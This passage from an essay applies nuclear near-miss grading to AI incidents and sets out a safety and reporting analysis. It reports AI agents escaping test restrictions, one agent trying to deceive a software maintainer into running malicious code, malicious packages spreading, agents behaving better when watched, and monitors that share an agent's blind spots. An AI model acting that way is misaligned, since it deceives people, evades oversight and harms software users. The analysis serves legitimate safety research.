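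In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down automatically, and the backup generators and pumps started. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) estimates that this event had a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage. Neither event damaged a reactor core, but the first was 100,000 times as likely to have done so.

### How well the grades have held up

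On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the core melted. The NRC gives the Davis-Besse event a grade of 1 in 1,000, high enough to make it a significant precursor. But the programme began only after Three Mile Island, so the grade came too late to help. It may also be too low, because it is hard to estimate the chance that operators will misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, as they did at Three Mile Island.

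One accident can't show whether a grade of 1 in 1,000 was right, but the grades can be tested together. If they are accurate, their sum should be close to the number of core-damage accidents. The results in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) imply a sum of about 1.1 for 4,300 years of American reactor operation. There was one core-damage accident in that time, Three Mile Island, and the sum excludes its grade.

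This is reassuring, but only a loose check. A true sum of 0.3 would still have given a 26 percent chance of at least one accident, and a true sum of 3 would have given a 20 percent chance of no more than one. So the grades could be about three times too high or too low on average without contradicting the record. Two events, the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California, also make up about 0.7 of the total.

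The programme is less clear evidence that reactors have become safer. It estimated 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 for 1980 and 1981. Wheatley and colleagues infer a hundredfold improvement after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. But Sattison (2004), who helped develop some of the programme's risk models, warns in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* against reading overall trends from the reports because the selection rules and risk models changed so much. Reactors probably did become safer, but some of the apparent improvement may come from the changes in method.

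The grades also show why counting near misses can mislead. The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, those two each carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

Sattison's figures for 1987 to 1997 allow a comparison with earthquakes:

| Chance of core damage | Precursors, 1987–1997 | If each step up were ten times rarer |
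|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 87 | 87 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 84 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 58 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.1 |

Reactor precursors don't follow anything like the Gutenberg–Richter law. The screening may have removed many of the smallest, much as instruments miss small earthquakes, but nobody could have used a fixed ratio to estimate the number of serious precursors from the number of minor ones. There is no reason to assume that AI incidents have such a ratio either.

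### An example with three safeguards

Suppose an AI agent can cause a disaster only if it gets past three safeguards, and each fails once in 20 trials. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000. One day the first two fail and the third holds. Once the first two had failed, the chance of a disaster was 5 percent, because only the third still had to fail.

Now suppose there was also a 30 percent chance that whatever disabled the first two would disable the third. The chance of disaster was then

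0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5 percent,

or about 34 percent. The shared cause matters far more than the third safeguard's ordinary failure rate. Halving that rate would only reduce the figure to about 32 percent, while removing the shared cause would bring it back to 5 percent.

The third safeguard did hold, though, which is also evidence. If the 30 percent is the probability of a fixed flaw that would disable the third safeguard every time, the event has ruled that flaw out, and 5 percent is the better figure. The 34 percent applies if the shared cause disables the third safeguard only sometimes, perhaps depending on which method an agent tries. The failure-memory rule is a good defence against complacency, but analysts who ignore every success can throw away useful information.

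More events would help distinguish a 5 percent chance of disaster per event from a 34 percent chance. Ten events like this one would all end without disaster about 60 percent of the time at the lower chance, but less than 2 percent of the time at the higher one.

### The maintainer who refused

During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent tried to trick an open-source maintainer into running malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Maintainers look after software that anyone can use and copy, so malicious code in one project can reach many other people.

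To grade this near miss, analysts would first have to say what counts as a disaster. Let it be serious harm to people who use the maintainer's software. Some of the relevant facts are known:

- The agent reached a real person outside the test.
- The maintainer's refusal stopped this attempt.
- The test allowed internet access and ran with reduced safeguards.

The rest would have to be estimated. The numbers below are invented, to show how much the answer depends on them:

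| What would have had to happen | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer runs the code | 5% | 50% |
| Other defences, such as automatic scans, miss it | 10% | 80% |
| It does serious harm before anyone stops it | 1% | 20% |
| All three | 0.005% | 8% |

The high figure is 1,600 times the low one. In the earlier example, where the loss from a pause was a fiftieth of the loss from a disaster, a pause was worthwhile if the probability of disaster was above 2 percent. These estimates can't settle whether the near miss would have justified a pause, but they show what to investigate. Researchers could measure the first probability by sending harmless imitations to maintainers who have agreed to take part. Refusal is not a reliable safeguard, because in another test that year a malicious package from an agent ended up on 15 systems.

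An agent can also ask more than one person. If each maintainer has a 5 percent chance of running the code, and their decisions are independent, an agent that approaches 50 of them has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one who will. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can keep looking for a weaker safeguard, so its risk model would have to include repeated attempts.

### Reporting near misses

Before anyone can grade a near miss, someone has to report it. Proposals for AI reporting systems often use aviation as their model. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes the names before publishing anything. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system excludes accidents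 and crimes.

In an AI version, an independent body would collect reports from companies and their employees, remove identifying details and share the lessons. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treat anonymity, legal protection and the choice between a regulator and a separate agency as central design questions. The US guidance of October 2026 already invites companies to report control near-misses to the government.

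Anonymity would be harder in AI than in aviation. Aviation has many thousands of pilots, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so the details of an incident may reveal which company was involved. Removing those details could also remove what others would learn from the incident. A company might also worry that its reports of near misses could be used as evidence in lawsuits against it.

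Even a well-designed voluntary reporting scheme will miss a lot. According to the National Academies, Tjerk van der Schaaf of Eindhoven University of Technology told a workshop on accident precursors that "blind spots" leave many types of near miss unreported. Voluntary reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they are a poor measure of how often failures happen.

The nuclear industry relies on legal duties instead. Sattison notes that plants almost always comply because the NRC keeps permanent inspectors at each one and the penalties for not reporting are severe. A reporting system for AI could combine both approaches, with compulsory reports for escapes from a test and a confidential channel for less obvious problems. Regulators could use the compulsory reports to calculate how often escapes happen, and the confidential ones to learn what else to ask about.

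### Objections

There is no accepted risk model for AI systems. A reactor's safeguards are physical equipment whose failure rates engineers know from years of tests. The risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 kinds of starting event and has over 10,000 pages of documentation, according to Wheatley and colleagues. But the first models in the NRC's programme were just two sets of generic event trees, one for each main type of American reactor, and they covered only four kinds of starting event.

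AI companies could start in the same way, with a simple tree for an agent that tries to leave a test. They have an advantage, because they can run the same test thousands of times to see how often a safeguard fails. The results will be too optimistic if agents behave better when they know someone is testing them. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to put off building the models.

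A more damaging problem is that safeguards may fail together, which can raise a grade severalfold, as in the example above. At the Kewaunee nuclear plant in Wisconsin in 1975, small resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the filters of all three emergency feedwater pumps. Nuclear risk models now include shared causes of failure, and the Leibstadt model has 350 groups of equipment that could fail together.

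Shared causes of failure may be more common in AI. If a company uses one model as an agent and a copy of it as the monitor, both may misjudge the same action. Testers can check for this by measuring how often the monitor misses harmful actions that the agent actually takes, instead of relying on the monitor's average performance. Until then, they should not multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

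Capabilities also change between a small event and a large one. A safeguard that stops 95 percent of attempts by one model may stop only half of those by its successor, which would raise the chance of disaster in the three-safeguard example from 5 to 50 percent. A grade therefore applies to a particular model and set of safeguards, and an old grade is a poor forecast even if it was accurate at the time. Companies could replay old near misses with each new model and grade them again, but this would not cover methods that only the new model can find.

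The most fundamental objection comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before people can work out what is happening. An event tree contains only the paths someone thought of, and Perrow would expect the worst accidents to take other paths.

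The nuclear record partly supports him. Wheatley and colleagues, citing an NRC paper, report that NRC's risk models did not capture 30 percent of American precursors from 2000 to 2010. Similarly, an event tree for OpenAI's tests would probably not have included hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board.

The NRC still identified those precursors, because its screening rules pick up any event that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage. Analysts can then add the missing path to the model. Near misses are therefore one of the best ways to discover paths that nobody had listed, though they can't reveal a path that leads to disaster the first time events follow it.

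A grade can be too low because the model omits some paths to disaster. People can also rescue a situation in ways that no model includes, as the operators at Browns Ferry did. Perrow's argument is a strong reason not to treat a low grade as proof of safety, but a much weaker reason to doubt a high one, since a known path to disaster is still dangerous if the model has missed others.

### Ranking near misses without exact numbers

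A rough grade can still be enough to decide which near misses to investigate first. Wheatley and colleagues propose simplified reactor models that estimate the chance of core damage only to the nearest power of ten. Even that precision may be too ambitious for AI at first, but investigators can ask what stopped each event and whether anyone had planned it that way.

Three incidents in 2026 were stopped at different points. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent never got past the restriction on internet access. On 20 September, another did get out, and its run ended only when a person stepped in. In the UK tests, the attempt to plant malicious code ended because a stranger was careful.

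On this basis, the May attempt ranks lowest and the UK attempt highest, though possibly none of the three came close to a disaster. The order could change if, for example, investigators found that several other defences would have caught the malicious code.

A ranking of this kind is only as reliable as investigators' knowledge of the safeguards that remained. Two safeguards that have never faced a capable agent may protect less well than one that has stopped hundreds of attempts. If the possible ranges for two near misses overlap widely, investigators should treat them as equally urgent. They can then test the remaining safeguard in each case, starting with the one that is easiest to test.
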